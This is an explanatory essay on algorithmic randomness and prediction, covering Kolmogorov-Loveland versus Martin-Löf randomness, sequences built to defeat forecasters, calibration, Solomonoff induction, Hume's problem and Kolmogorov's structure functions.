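The test does not need to know which systems they chose. At level m, it runs all programs in parallel. Whenever a program of d bits outputs a system of at least 2d + m + 1 equations, the test adds all the sequences that satisfy the system. At level 10, for example, a system from a 100-bit program must have at least 211 equations. There are 2^d programs of length d, and each adds a set with probability at most 2^-(2d+m+1). Together, the programs of length d add at most 2^-(d+m+1), and the total over all lengths is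 at most

2^-(m+1) + 2^-(m+2) + 2^-(m+3) + ... = 2^-m.

This is therefore a Martin-Löf test. Liu and Meng choose the system for block j so that a program short enough for level j outputs it, so every sequence they construct is in every level and fails the test.

The hard part is choosing systems of equations that also defeat the gamblers. Mathematicians can number all computable strategies, although no program can produce the numbered list, and block j only has to resist strategies 1 to j. Each bit a gambler reads from a block is either fair or *forced*, meaning that the equations and the bits she has already read determine it. If she reads a whole block with r equations, in any order, exactly r of its bits are forced. Liu and Meng have to ensure that she stakes very little on those bits.

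They first prove that any computable strategy can be replaced by a more cautious one that succeeds on the same sequences. In the new strategy, the squares of the fractions of capital staked add up to at most one half. For a gambler who always stakes half her capital on 1, their scaling rule reduces the stakes to 1/4, 1/5, 1/6 and so on of her capital. If three quarters of the bits are ones, her capital still grows without bound, but only roughly as fast as the square root of the number of bits.

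Next, they hide the block in a much larger *pool* of positions. For a system of r equations, the pool has r^8 positions and the block has r^2. A finite search produces a list of r^24 candidate systems, with each position in the pool appearing in only a tiny share of them. With r = 1,000, the pool has 10^24 positions, the block has a million, and no position appears in more than two out of every 10^18 candidates.

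The limit on the gambler's stakes means that the fractions she stakes on the whole pool add up to at most about 7 × 10^11. Because this total is spread over 10^24 positions, the fractions she stakes on the block add up to less than two millionths when averaged over the candidates. Some candidate must therefore be at least as good as the average for all of the first j gamblers at once.

The program can specify the system by giving the number of the candidate to use. With r = 1,000, the list has 10^72 entries, so this number takes about 240 bits, while the system has 1,000 equations. The program must also include the first j strategies and all the earlier blocks. That part may be long, but it does not grow with r, so Liu and Meng can make r as large as necessary.

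Each equation also needs a *right-hand side*, which determines whether its sum is even or odd. Writing these down would take r bits and cancel the saving, so the program has to compute them. If the right-hand sides were coin tosses, the bits of the block would look like ordinary coin tosses to the gambler, so her stakes on forced bits would be small on average over all 2^r choices. Some choice must be at least as good as this average. The program finds one by simulating the first j gamblers on every choice and taking the best.

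A program can only simulate gamblers up to a deadline, so Liu and Meng must also handle forced bits that come later. They choose the pool so that each of the first j gamblers will probably either read all of it or leave at least a fixed fraction of it unread forever. A gambler who reads all of it has probably finished the block by the deadline, and one who leaves that fraction unread will probably never meet a forced bit. With r = 1,000, even a gambler who leaves only one percent of the block unread leaves 10,000 bits, and there are only 1,000 equations. For most candidates, those bits can satisfy the equations whatever she has already seen, so every bit she reads is still fair.

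For a given gambler, the average sum of the fractions she stakes on forced bits before the deadline is less than 0.04 × 2^-j in block j, for every block from some point on. The probability that she meets a forced bit after the deadline is at most 0.08 × 2^-j. Both bounds have finite totals over all the blocks. With probability 1, she therefore meets late forced bits in only finitely many blocks, and all the fractions a_1, a_2, a_3, ... that she ever stakes on forced bits have a finite sum. Even if she wins every one of these bets, they multiply her capital by at most

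(1 + a_1)(1 + a_2)(1 + a_3)... ≤ e^(a_1 + a_2 + a_3 + ...),

which is finite. Her bets on fair bits cannot make her capital unbounded either, because the squares of those stakes have a finite sum. There are only countably many computable strategies, so with probability 1 all of them fail on the same sequence.

Liu and Meng used OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to help construct the systems and develop the proof. Kjos-Hanssen (2026) reports in *Base dependence and lowness for Kolmogorov-Loveland randomness* that the proof checker Lean has verified the theorem.

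Liu and Meng's result is the counterpart of Ville's for a much stronger class of gamblers. Ville's sequence satisfies every selection rule, and theirs defeats every computable betting strategy, but a coin has no chance of producing either one.

### How close the two notions are

Any Kolmogorov-Loveland random sequence that failed a test for randomness would still be very nearly random. For any fixed percentage, even one percent, programs can compress only finitely many of its opening stretches by that much. By contrast, according to Merkle and colleagues, some sequences that no computable left-to-right gambler can beat have opening stretches that programs can compress to about a third of their length.

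Muchnik proved a related result about smaller savings. If a program can compute, for each number c, the length of an opening stretch that is compressible by at least c bits, then the sequence is not Kolmogorov-Loveland random. In a sequence like Liu and Meng's, the savings must therefore grow without limit, but no program can compute in advance where they occur.

Merkle and colleagues also proved that if a program divides the positions of a Kolmogorov-Loveland random sequence into two infinite sets, the bits at the positions in at least one set form a Martin-Löf random sequence. Suppose both the even and odd halves failed a Martin-Löf test. At each level, the test's program eventually prints an opening string of each half. For one half, say the even one, this takes at least as long as for the other at infinitely many levels.

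A gambler can use this by reading the even half, without betting, until it fails the test at some level. She then bets that the odd half begins with one of the strings printed so far at that level. At infinitely many levels the odd half has already failed by then, so her bet is correct. These strings have a small total probability, so a correct bet pays very well. A second gambler does the same with the halves swapped, and one of the two must succeed.

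One half of the sequence is random, and the other half can be divided again, so repeating the division gives a much larger random part. After ten divisions, all but one in every 1,024 positions together form a Martin-Löf random sequence. In their 2022 paper, Kjos-Hanssen and Webb cite their earlier result that a single program can turn any Kolmogorov-Loveland random sequence into a Martin-Löf random one.

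Petrović (2026), in *How far is Kolmogorov-Loveland randomness from Martin-Löf randomness?*, showed that a simple selection rule can extract a Martin-Löf random sequence from any Kolmogorov-Loveland random sequence. The rule must be computable, move only forwards, and never reach the same position by two different histories. One such rule starts at position 1 and moves from position n to position 2n if the bit there is 0 and to position 2n + 1 if it is 1. It reads only 20 of the first million or so bits.

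Petrović's proof uses two gamblers. If the bits along the path fail a test, one gambler reads the same positions but reads the first one last, and bets that its bit matches the path. She can lose this bet only if the sequence also matches another path that the test has caught. Different paths share no positions after they separate, so this is rare, and the other gambler can bet on it at long odds.

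A rule that always selects the even positions does not have this property. Kjos-Hanssen's lemmas allow all of Liu and Meng's blocks to be in even positions, and then the even half fails a Martin-Löf test. Petrović also proved that the any-order game is essential. For every program that turns sequences into sequences, there is a sequence that no computable left-to-right gambler can beat but that the program does not turn into a Martin-Löf random sequence.

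Whether a number is Martin-Löf random does not depend on the base it is written in, but Kjos-Hanssen proved that some numbers are Kolmogorov-Loveland random in base 4 and not in base 2. Each base-4 digit stands for two bits, so a gambler who reads base-4 digits learns both bits at once. Kjos-Hanssen places Liu and Meng's blocks alternately in even and odd positions, so that both halves of the binary sequence fail a test. A gambler who reads single bits can then succeed by reading ahead in one half and betting on the other, but one who reads base-4 digits can't. This is a good reason not to define random numbers by the any-order game, since whether a number is random should not depend on how it is written.

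### Structure that can be checked but not predicted

A gambler could beat Liu and Meng's sequences by dividing her money among all the systems of equations that short programs output, if she could wait without limit before each bet. A computable gambler can run the programs for any finite time, but she has no way of knowing whether one that has not yet halted will output a system involving the next bit. If she bets too soon, the program may halt after she has already read the bits that it links. Her winnings with unlimited waiting are computably enumerable but not computable, which is the difference that Schnorr objected to.

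Kjos-Hanssen made the role of waiting precise. Given a function g that no computable function eventually bounds from above, he constructed sequences that no computable gambler can beat but that a gambler with a table of the values of g can. She only has to wait g(r) steps for a system of r equations.

Someone with the complete record can wait for the program to halt and then check the bits. Suppose a 100-bit program outputs a system of 300 equations and a record of data satisfies all of them. There are fewer than 2^101 programs of up to 100 bits, so the probability that coin tosses would satisfy at least one such system is less than 2^-199. Anyone can verify the equations by adding up bits. With the program, the record can also be shortened by nearly 200 bits, because the equations determine 300 of its bits from the others.

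No computable betting strategy can exploit Liu and Meng's sequences, but a test can detect structure in them. Even if every computable method of predicting a sequence fails, the sequence may still have regularities beyond those expected from coin tossing. Martin-Löf's definition rules out such regularities because it counts what a test can eventually find in a sequence, even if the test finds it too late for anyone to bet on.

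## Sequences built to make every forecast fail

No computable gambler can win unlimited money on a Martin-Löf random sequence. Someone who guesses each next bit by a computable rule is therefore right half of the time in the limit, because otherwise a gambler could win unlimited money by betting on those guesses or against them. A sequence could only be less predictable than this if it made such guesses wrong more than half of the time.

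### Reversing the forecast

For any one forecasting method, it is easy to write a sequence that makes every forecast fail. In 1963 the American philosopher Hilary Putnam used such a sequence against Rudolf Carnap's attempt to define a "degree of confirmation", a number for how strongly the evidence so far supports a hypothesis. In his paper, reprinted as *'Degree of confirmation' and inductive logic* (1979), Putnam argued that no such definition could match a reasonably good human judge of evidence. Sterkenburg's *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine* sets out the two conditions Putnam placed on a forecasting method. If the bits follow a computable rule, the probability that the method gives to the correct next bit must eventually rise above one half and stay there. The method must also be computable, since otherwise nobody could follow it.

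No computable method can predict every computable sequence. For any such method, a program can calculate the probability it gives to a 1 before each bit, then write 0 if that probability is more than one half and 1 otherwise. The resulting sequence is computable, but the method never gives the next bit a probability above one half.

For example, after n bits, h of them ones, Laplace's rule of succession gives a probability of (h + 1)/(n + 2) that the next bit is a 1.

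| Bits so far | none | 1 | 10 | 101 | 1010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of a 1 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 3/5 | 1/2 |
| Next bit | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A sequence built to make Laplace's rule fail is 101010... forever. The rule uses only the count of ones, which always stays close to the count of zeros, so its forecasts never reflect the alternation, even though the pattern is obvious.

The same is true whatever computable method we reverse, although the resulting sequence is usually less simple. Adding a few instructions to the method gives a program that writes out the whole sequence, so a forecaster who runs that program gets every bit right. We can reverse her forecasts too, but that produces a different sequence, which another forecaster predicts perfectly. No sequence can make every yes-or-no guesser do worse than chance, because for each guesser there is another who always says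 the opposite, so if one is right 30 percent of the time, the other is right 70 percent.

Putnam concluded that there can be no "cleverest possible" learning machine. He thought a machine should be able to learn patterns such as a row of objects in which exactly those at prime-numbered positions are red. Carnap replied that no physicist would take such a law seriously, and that he wanted to consider only laws in which each object depends on a fixed number of those just before it. Putnam answered that scientists could establish the prime-number law if it were true, so a reconstruction of their reasoning should be able to do so too. Putnam's argument is stronger, because under Carnap's restriction the method would miss patterns that people can find.

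Putnam thought scientists escape his argument because they rely on theories. They propose hypotheses over time and accept the earliest one that still fits all the data. If anyone ever proposes the true rule, scientists will eventually accept it and never give it up. Sterkenburg objects that this procedure faces the same problem as Carnap's, because its success depends on where the proposals come from. If a program supplies them, the whole procedure is computable, and a sequence built to do the opposite of each of its predictions follows a computable rule that the program never proposes.

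### A sequence that is always a surprise

*A Pseudorandom Sequence* (Ehrenfeucht and Mycielski, 1992) constructs a sequence that starts with 0 and continues with the opposite of whatever bit a certain predictor guesses. The predictor finds the longest stretch at the end of the sequence that has occurred before, looks up its most recent earlier occurrence, and guesses the bit that followed it there. If no ending has occurred before, it guesses a repeat of the last bit. On any sequence that ends up repeating a fixed block forever, this predictor eventually stops making mistakes.

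| Bits so far | Longest ending seen before | Guess | Next bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 | 1 |
| 01 | none | 1 | 0 |
| 010 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0100 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 01001 | 01 | 0 | 1 |
| 010011 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0100110 | 10 | 0 | 1 |

The sequence continues 01001101011100010000..., and it contains every finite string. To prove this, Ehrenfeucht and Mycielski suppose that some strings occur only finitely often and take a shortest one, vb, where b is its last bit. Since v is shorter, it occurs infinitely often. It can therefore be extended to the left into a string u that also occurs infinitely often and is longer than the initial part of the sequence that contains every occurrence of vb. Then b never follows u. But when u occurs for the second time, the prediction is the bit that followed it the first time, and the sequence has the opposite bit. Both bits have then followed u, which is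 a contradiction.

Local order is therefore unavoidable here too, but for a different reason than in random sequences. Every string turns up because the rule keeps choosing the bit that did not come up last time. The statistician I. J. Good, who commented on the paper, proposed the name "Gambler's Fallacy sequence" and expected the bits to be more evenly spread than coin tosses. He divided the first 1,295 bits into 37 rows of 35 and found that the number of ones varied so little between rows that coin tosses would be as even only about once in 770 trials.

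*On the Ehrenfeucht-Mycielski Balance Conjecture* (Kieffer and Szpankowski, 2007) reports that nobody had yet proved that the proportion of ones in the Ehrenfeucht-Mycielski sequence tends to one half. With or without a proof, a gambler who knows the rule that generates the sequence can double her money on every bit.

### Reversing the best possible predictor

These sequences are predictable because someone can compute the predictor behind them. In *An anti-inductive sequence*, a post on the web forum LessWrong, Viliam (2024) asked what happens when the predictor is the best one imaginable. He began with a phone app that made him choose a four-digit PIN. It rejected his first random choice because a digit occurred twice, and his second because the digits were in ascending order. These rules were meant to block PINs that weren't random enough, but each made guessing easier by ruling out options.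 The first alone cuts the 10,000 possible PINs to 5,040. Viliam wondered what the most unpredictable sequence would look like.

Viliam chose a prediction method that Solomonoff proposed in 1964. It gives every program that writes an endless sequence a weight of 2^-k, where k is the program's length in bits, and discards each program as soon as it writes a wrong bit. To predict the next bit, it compares the total weight of the surviving programs that write a 0 with that of the programs that write a 1. Viliam's sequence always takes the less favoured bit, or 0 if there is a tie. Using an informal idea of which patterns are simple, he worked out that it would begin 011, and was unsure how to continue. The exact bits depend on the programming language, and no program can compute them all.

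One reply gave the sequence 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, ... as a small example. Each number is one more than the simplest polynomial through the earlier numbers would predict, so the sequence defeats every polynomial, but doubling is an easy rule to find if other kinds of rules are considered. Another reply generalised that a sequence can be unpredictable for a limited class of methods but computable for a wider class. Viliam agreed that his sequence always lies outside the set of predictors he reverses. He argued that a program with weight p must make a mistake within 1/p steps, because each step it survives eliminates other programs whose combined weight is at least p.

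The programs fail much sooner. A program of k bits has weight 2^-k, and if every program marks its own end, the weights add up to at most 1. Each bit of the sequence eliminates at least half of the remaining weight, so the programs left after n bits have a total weight of at most 2^-n. A k-bit program therefore cannot survive more than k bits of the sequence.

This also shows that the sequence Viliam defined is Martin-Löf random, as one of the replies suspected. Suppose a program prints the first n bits of the sequence. With c extra bits of instructions, where c doesn't depend on n, it would go on to print zeros forever and be one of the survivors after n bits. The extended program's weight is then at most 2^-n, so it has at least n bits, and the original has at least n - c. By the Levin-Schnorr theorem, a bound of this kind for every n implies Martin-Löf randomness.

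Hutter and Muchnik had already used nearly the same rule to construct a random sequence in *On Semimeasures Predicting Martin-Löf Random Sequences* (2007). Their rule uses M(x), the probability that a universal computer fed with coin tosses produces an output beginning with x. The n-th bit is 0 if this keeps M of the first n bits at or below 2^-n, and 1 otherwise. This sequence is random and a program can approximate it from below, so it is the Omega of some universal computer.

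Solomonoff's predictor is wrong on every bit of Viliam's sequence, whereas it would be right about half of the time on coin tosses. But the sequence is harder to predict than coin tosses only for that predictor, and anyone who could compute its predictions could reverse them and always be right. For Hutter and Muchnik's sequence, access to the halting sequence is enough to do this. Computable guessers are still right half of the time, as they are on any random sequence.

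Another reply to Viliam suggested that a good predictor would eventually notice that the sequence's rule contained a copy of the predictor, and would need a third answer for such cases. Forecasters who give probabilities can answer one half.

### Sequences without frequencies

Random sequences are still regular in one respect, because their frequencies of 0s and 1s converge. Most sequences lack even this regularity, if "most" is meant in the sense of *Baire category*. This sense can be defined by a game in which Alice and Bob take turns adding any finite number of bits to a string. Most sequences have a property if Bob can guarantee that the infinite sequence they produce has it, whatever Alice does.

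Bob can make the share of ones swing between 0 and 100 percent forever. If Alice starts with ten bits, he adds 990 zeros, so that at most 1 percent of the bits are ones, and then 99,000 ones, which raises the share to at least 99 percent. On later turns he aims for 0.1 and 99.9 percent, and then for values even closer to 0 and 100. He can also finish each turn with the next string in the list 0, 1, 00, 01 and so on, so the result contains every finite string. Alice cannot prevent this, because she has to hand over the string after finitely many bits.

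Calude, Meyerstein and Salomaa (2011), in *The Universe is lawless or "Pantôn chrêmatôn metron anthrôpon einai"*, accordingly write that the law of large numbers is false in the sense of Baire category, and that most real numbers "do not obey any probability laws". They take this as a sign that randomness pervades the number system. By Martin-Löf's definition, though, no sequence without stable frequencies is random. Such sequences have probability 0, while the Martin-Löf random sequences have probability 1 but are negligible in the sense of Baire category.

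The two senses of "most" give different answers because they account for rare events differently. A coin produces 990 zeros in a row with probability 2^-990, so sequences that need such runs again and again are rare in the probabilistic sense. Bob only needs the run to be possible. Both senses are valid, but only the probabilistic one describes what coin tossing would produce, so a claim about what is typical of all possible worlds depends on which sense is meant.

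A sequence without stable frequencies can still be easy to beat. Suppose a gambler stakes half of her capital on 0 every time. Ten wrong bets leave her with 1/1,024 of her money, but Bob's 990 zeros then multiply it by 1.5^990, or about 2^579. She loses these winnings during the run of ones, but Bob's next run of zeros can be long enough to take her capital to a new record. If he does this on every turn, her capital has no upper limit. The sequences that break the laws of chance most severely therefore have predictable structure that a simple strategy can exploit.

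### What a forecaster can guarantee

A common way to score probability forecasts is the *log loss*, which is log2(1/p) if the forecaster gave probability p to the bit that occurred. A forecaster who gives 90 percent to one value of the next bit loses 0.15 bits if that value occurs and 3.32 bits if it doesn't. A forecaster who always gives probability one half loses exactly one bit per symbol on any sequence.

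If a gambler divides her money between 0 and 1 in proportion to the forecasts, a total loss of L under this score over n bits leaves her with 2^(n-L) times her starting capital. On a Martin-Löf random sequence, no computable forecaster's total loss ever falls below n by more than a fixed amount, since otherwise the gambler would win unlimited money. Always forecasting one half guarantees a loss of exactly n on any sequence, so in this sense no sequence is less predictable than a random one. A sequence can make a particular forecaster lose more than n, but only if she forecasts something other than one half.

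She can do better on orderly sequences without giving up much of this protection. She gives each forecaster on a list a starting weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and always announces the weighted average of their forecasts. After each bit she multiplies every forecaster's weight by the probability he gave to that bit, then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1 again. Sterkenburg (2026) states in *Solomonoff Induction* that on every sequence, however long, her total loss exceeds that of any forecaster on the list by at most log2(1/w), where w is his starting weight. This holds because the probability she gives to the whole sequence is the sum of the forecasters' probabilities for it, weighted by their starting weights, so it is at least w times his.

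A forecaster who starts with equal confidence in 1,000 others loses less than ten bits more in total than the best of them. Over the first 1,000 bits of 101010..., Laplace's rule loses about 1,005 bits, while a forecaster who gives 99 percent to each alternation loses 14.5. Someone who starts with equal confidence in both loses at most 15.5.

Putnam's argument also applies to the average. A program that can run all the forecasters on the list can also compute their average and, at each step, write a symbol to which the average gives a probability of at most one half. The average then loses at least one bit per symbol, and a forecaster with weight w in the average can do at most log2(1/w) bits better in total. A single computable sequence can therefore be nearly as unpredictable as coin tosses for a thousand forecasters at once, although someone outside the list can predict it perfectly.

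When a guesser predicts bits using a list of rules, the number of errors she makes depends on whether the true rule is on the list. *When is Inductive Inference Possible?* (Lu, 2024) describes the same procedure that Putnam attributed to scientists, following the earliest rule that has made no mistake. Each mistake eliminates a rule, so if the n-th rule is the true one, the guesser makes at most n errors, even on an infinite list. If the truth may lie outside the list, a guesser who randomises can keep her expected number of errors within roughly √T of the best rule's after T bits. No method can guarantee a much smaller gap. In 10,000 coin tosses, the better of the two rules "always heads" and "always tails" is right about 5,040 times on average, but nobody can foresee which rule it will be, so a guesser averages only 5,000.

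### Calibration

A weather forecaster is *calibrated* if it rains on about 30 percent of the days for which she says 30 percent, and similarly for every other number. If she uses a fixed rule, an opponent can always prevent her from being calibrated by making it rain exactly when she gives rain a probability below one half. It then rains on 100 percent of the days for which she gives any number below 50 percent, and on 0 percent of the others. According to *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022), the statistician David Oakes published a result of this kind in 1985, and Philip Dawid explicitly connected it with Putnam's argument.

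In the 1990s Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra found that a forecaster can avoid this failure by choosing her forecasts partly at random. The opponent may know her method and all her past forecasts, but he must decide on the weather before she makes her random choice.

In a simple version, the forecaster uses forecasts in steps of ten percentage points and keeps a separate record for each. If she has never used some forecast, or its record is perfectly accurate, she announces that one. Otherwise, since it cannot have rained too rarely on her 0 percent days or too often on her 100 percent days, there must be two neighbouring forecasts of which the lower has been too low and the higher too high. Suppose it has rained too often on her 30 percent days and too rarely on her 40 percent days. She then chooses between 30 and 40 at random. Rain makes the 30 percent record worse and the 40 percent record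 better, and a dry day does the opposite. If she picks the odds according to the sizes of the two errors, the effects nearly cancel on average, whatever the opponent does. With finer steps, she can make her long-run errors as small as she likes.

This works on every sequence, including Bob's, which have no stable frequencies. Someone who knows nothing about the weather can therefore be calibrated, so calibration is weak evidence of knowledge. A forecaster who always says 50 percent on 101010... is perfectly calibrated but misses the alternating pattern, which determines every digit.

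### Learning from a computable source

Stronger guarantees are possible if the bits come from a computable source, meaning that a program can calculate the probability of each next bit from the bits before it. A fair coin is one example and a biased coin whose bias changes by a computable rule is another. So is any computable sequence, whose source gives every bit probability 1. Solomonoff proved in 1978 that the universal predictor based on M learns all of them. Let m_t be its probability for a 0 at step t and let s_t be the true probability. Hutter and Muchnik give the bound as

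expected sum of (m_t - s_t)² over all t ≤ ½ ln(1/w),

where w is about 2^-K and K is the length of the shortest program for the source.

The universal predictor's expected squared errors, measured against the source's true probabilities, have a finite sum even over an infinite sequence. If the source has a program of 1,000 bits, the sum is at most about 347, plus a constant that depends on the universal computer. Ignoring that constant, no more than about 35,000 forecasts on average are ever off by more than ten percentage points. A sequence built by reversing a computable forecaster's predictions also comes from a computable source, so the universal predictor's forecasts of it eventually become accurate.

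The guarantee holds with probability 1 but does not cover every random sequence. Hutter and Muchnik constructed a universal predictor whose forecasts do not converge to one half on a particular Martin-Löf random sequence. Wherever that sequence has a 0 followed by a 1, which happens at a quarter of all positions, the predictor gives the 0 a probability of at least two thirds. A bettor using these forecasts cannot win an unlimited amount on a random sequence, so losses elsewhere must offset the gains at these positions.

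No one can use the universal predictor as it stands because, by Putnam's argument, it is not computable. Sterkenburg proves that no program can approximate its forecasts from below, with estimates that only rise toward them. If one could, we could write ones until the estimated probability of another 1 exceeded one half, then write a 0, then return to ones, and so on forever. The predictor would err infinitely often on this computable sequence, contradicting Solomonoff's theorem, which implies that it learns every computable sequence. A program can only produce estimates that eventually converge to the forecasts, with no way to tell how close they are at any stage.

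A forecaster must decide at each step when to stop refining her estimate. If a program makes this decision, her whole method is computable, and we can build a sequence that defeats it by always choosing the outcome it rates less likely. If no program can make it, nobody could carry out her method. Letting forecasters consult the halting sequence doesn't help, because the same argument applies to methods that use it. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* uses this argument against two common defences of the theory, that its forecasts converge whichever universal computer one starts from and that computers can approximate them. The defences conflict because a computable approximation loses the convergence.

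### Hume's problem

In the eighteenth century, David Hume asked what reason anyone has to expect the future to resemble the past. Citing past success assumes the point in question. The twentieth-century German philosopher Hans Reichenbach accepted that nobody can prove induction will work, but argued that it will work if anything does. His example was the *straight rule*, which estimates the long-run frequency as the frequency observed so far. The estimate converges to the limiting frequency whenever one exists, and no method could find a limit that doesn't exist.

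The argument does not single out the straight rule, because many other rules also converge to any limit that exists. One such rule estimates 90 percent for the first billion bits and follows the straight rule afterwards. The straight rule is also not the best choice in every world. On 101010... it correctly finds a frequency of one half, but that number alone does not let anyone predict the next bit better than chance.

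Sterkenburg notes that the theorems on combining forecasters are central to a more recent proposal by the philosopher Gerhard Schurz, called *meta-induction*. Schurz applies induction to prediction methods instead of events. A person compares the methods available to her, including clairvoyants, and weights their forecasts by their past success. The theorems guarantee that in the long run she does about as well as the best of them on every sequence, without assuming anything about the uniformity of nature. Schurz then argues from experience that ordinary induction has so far been more successful than its rivals, so a person who weights methods by success now has reason to rely on it.

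This improves on Reichenbach's argument because it does not need limiting frequencies, so it covers Bob's sequences, and because it limits the loss at every finite stage. But it guarantees only that she will not fall far behind the methods on her list. On a sequence that always goes against their average forecast, all of them do about as badly as coin tossing, and she does no better. Putnam also showed that she cannot put every computable method on the list and still have a method she can carry out.

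Hume's problem of induction arises when methods with equal records disagree about what comes next. Suppose the first 1,000 bits are all ones. One forecaster has always been certain of a 1, and another follows the rule "1 up to position 1,000 and 0 after that". Both have predicted every bit correctly, so their relative weights have not changed, and someone who trusted them equally at the start must still do so. Solomonoff would give more weight to the shorter program. On ordinary computers that is the program that prints only ones, but on some universal computers it is the one that switches after position 1,000. The theorems hold for any choice of starting weights, so they do not determine which forecaster to trust on the next bit.

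## Strings that have no good model

A string of coin tosses is unpredictable, but a fair coin is an excellent model of it. Strings with no good model exist in mathematics, but they are not the random ones. Whether any occur in nature depends on a principle that nobody can prove.

Kolmogorov made the idea of a model exact by describing a string x in two parts. One part is the model, a finite set A of strings that includes x. The other is the place of x in the set. If A has 1,024 members, 10 bits are enough to state the place, and in general it takes log2|A| bits, where |A| is the number of members. A program can rebuild x from the two parts, so, apart from a few bits to mark where the first part ends,

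K(x) ≤ K(A) + log2|A|.

A good model is simple, which means that K(A) is small, and has x as a typical member. Any member of A can be output by a program of about log2|A| bits that is given the list of A, because the program only has to state the member's place. A typical member has no program much shorter than this. The *shortfall* of x, which mathematicians call its randomness deficiency, is the number of bits by which its best program beats that length:

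shortfall of x in A = log2|A| - K(x|A),

where K(x|A) is the length of the shortest program that outputs x when given the list of A. At most about one member in 2^b has a shortfall greater than b.

The million-bit string 010101... has a model whose only member is the string itself. A few lines of code can print this set, and identifying the string within it takes no additional bits.

A million-bit string with a 0 in every even position and a coin toss in every odd position has a good model, the set of all million-bit strings with zeros in the even positions. This set is simple, and specifying the string within it takes 500,000 bits, which are the coin tosses themselves. The set of all million-bit strings is just as simple but fits badly, because specifying the string within it takes a million bits, about 500,000 more than necessary. The set containing only the string fits perfectly but takes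 500,000 bits to describe.

The set of all million-bit strings is a nearly perfect model for a million coin tosses. Describing the set takes little more than the number 1,000,000, and an incompressible string is a typical member of it. Random strings are therefore among the easiest to model, along with strings of all zeros. The model does not help predict any bit, but it captures all the regularity in the string.

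### Shen's theorem

Kolmogorov called a string *(α, β)-stochastic* if some set of complexity at most α contains it and its shortfall in that set is at most β. A string is called *stochastic* if α and β can both be small, say a few times log2(n) for a string of n bits. All three examples are stochastic. According to *Algorithmic statistics revisited* (Vereshchagin and Shen, 2015), using probability distributions instead of sets as models changes α and β only by amounts on the order of log2(n), so the definition also covers models such as a biased coin.

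Every string meets the definition if α and β are large enough. Grouping the million-bit strings by their first 400,000 bits gives 2^400,000 groups of 2^600,000 strings each, so every million-bit string is about (400,000, 600,000)-stochastic. But such a group explains nothing as a model, because it only copies the string's first 400,000 bits.

In 1983 Alexander Shen proved that some strings have no simple good model. If 2α + β is less than n by a large enough multiple of log2(n), some n-bit string is not (α, β)-stochastic. The proof is easiest to follow with n = 1,000,000 and α = β = 300,000.

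Consider every set that has at most 2^600,000 members and can be printed by a program of up to 300,000 bits. There are fewer than 2^300,001 such programs, so these sets have fewer than 2^900,001 members in total. Most million-bit strings are therefore in none of the sets. Let u be the first such string in alphabetical order.

Although u is in no small, simple set, its complexity is only about 300,000 bits. Of the programs of up to 300,000 bits that halt, one runs longest. Given that program, we can run it, run all the others for the same length of time, collect the sets they print, and find u. This procedure describes u in at most 300,000 bits plus some fixed instructions and a few numbers.

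Any set of complexity up to 300,000 that contains u has more than 2^600,000 members, so giving u's position in the set takes more than 600,000 bits. A program of about 300,000 bits outputs u directly, so the shortfall is at least about 300,000 bits in every such set. The set containing only u has no shortfall, but describing it takes as many bits as describing u, so it does not separate a rule from noise.

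In *Algorithmic Statistics*, Gács, Tromp and Vitányi found the largest possible shortfall. For every k below n, there is a string of n bits with complexity at most k whose shortfall is at least n - k, minus a constant, in every set noticeably simpler than the string. With n = 1,000,000 and k = 300,000, this is 700,000 bits, whereas Shen's argument gives at most 400,000. No string of that complexity can have a larger shortfall in every such set, because its shortfall in the set of all million-bit strings is 700,000.

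These results assume that a model's program prints the whole set and halts. Vereshchagin and Shen (2016), in *Algorithmic statistics*, point out that every string would be stochastic if the program could list the members without ever indicating that the list was complete. A short program can list all strings of complexity up to 300,000 in this way, and u would be a typical member of that set.

### The structure function

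In 1974 Kolmogorov proposed looking at the best model of a string at every level of complexity. The *structure function* of x maps each number α to log2|A|, where A is the smallest set that contains x and has complexity at most α. It cannot fall below K(x) - α, because a description of A and the position of x in A together describe x, so they cannot be shorter than the shortest program for x. It must also fall by at least about one for each extra bit of complexity, since one more bit is enough to specify which half of the set contains x.

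The table gives rounded values for four strings of a million bits.

| Complexity of the model, up to | 010101... | Zeros in even positions, tosses in odd | Coin tosses | Antistochastic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 500,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 200,000 | 0 | 300,000 | 800,000 | 800,000 |
| 400,000 | 0 | 100,000 | 600,000 | 600,000 |
| 501,000 | 0 | 0 | 500,000 | 0 |

An *antistochastic* string is one whose structure function stays as high as possible for as long as possible. The one in the table has complexity 500,000, the same as the string with zeros in the even positions, but a very different curve. A 1,000-bit program is enough to separate the zeros from the coin tosses in the string with zeros. For the antistochastic string, models of up to almost 500,000 bits do no better than copying some of its bits, but a 500,000-bit program gives the whole string. Vereshchagin and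 Vitányi prove in *Kolmogorov's Structure Functions and Model Selection* that every curve within the two limits belongs to some string.

Kolmogorov used the curve to distinguish two meanings of "random". A string with no simple definition is random in a negative sense. Such a string is random in the positive sense of probability theory only if its curve reaches the lower limit at a small value of α and then follows it. Coin tosses are random in both senses, but the antistochastic string is random only in the negative sense.

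*Relativity of Depth and Sophistication* (2020) cites a theorem by Milovanov that if all but k bits of an antistochastic string of complexity k are erased, the remaining bits and a small amount of extra information determine the others. In the table's example, any 500,000 of the bits, with that extra information, are enough to recover the rest. This can take an extremely long time. Any program that outputs the string in less time than the slowest halting program of up to 500,000 bits takes to finish must be about a million bits long, so no practical compression software could shorten the string.

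Vereshchagin and Shen report that the structure function also gives the smallest total log loss that a forecaster with an α-bit program can achieve, up to terms of order log2(n). On the antistochastic string, a forecaster with a 1,000-bit program therefore loses about a million bits, as it would on coin tosses. A 400,000-bit program reduces the loss to about 600,000 bits, which the forecaster could also achieve by storing 400,000 of the string's bits and forecasting one half for the rest.

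### Why chance does not produce them

Coin tossing almost never produces a string without a good model. Such a string must be compressible, since otherwise the set of all strings of its length would be a good model. Among million-bit strings, fewer than one in 2^699,999 has a program of 300,000 bits or fewer.

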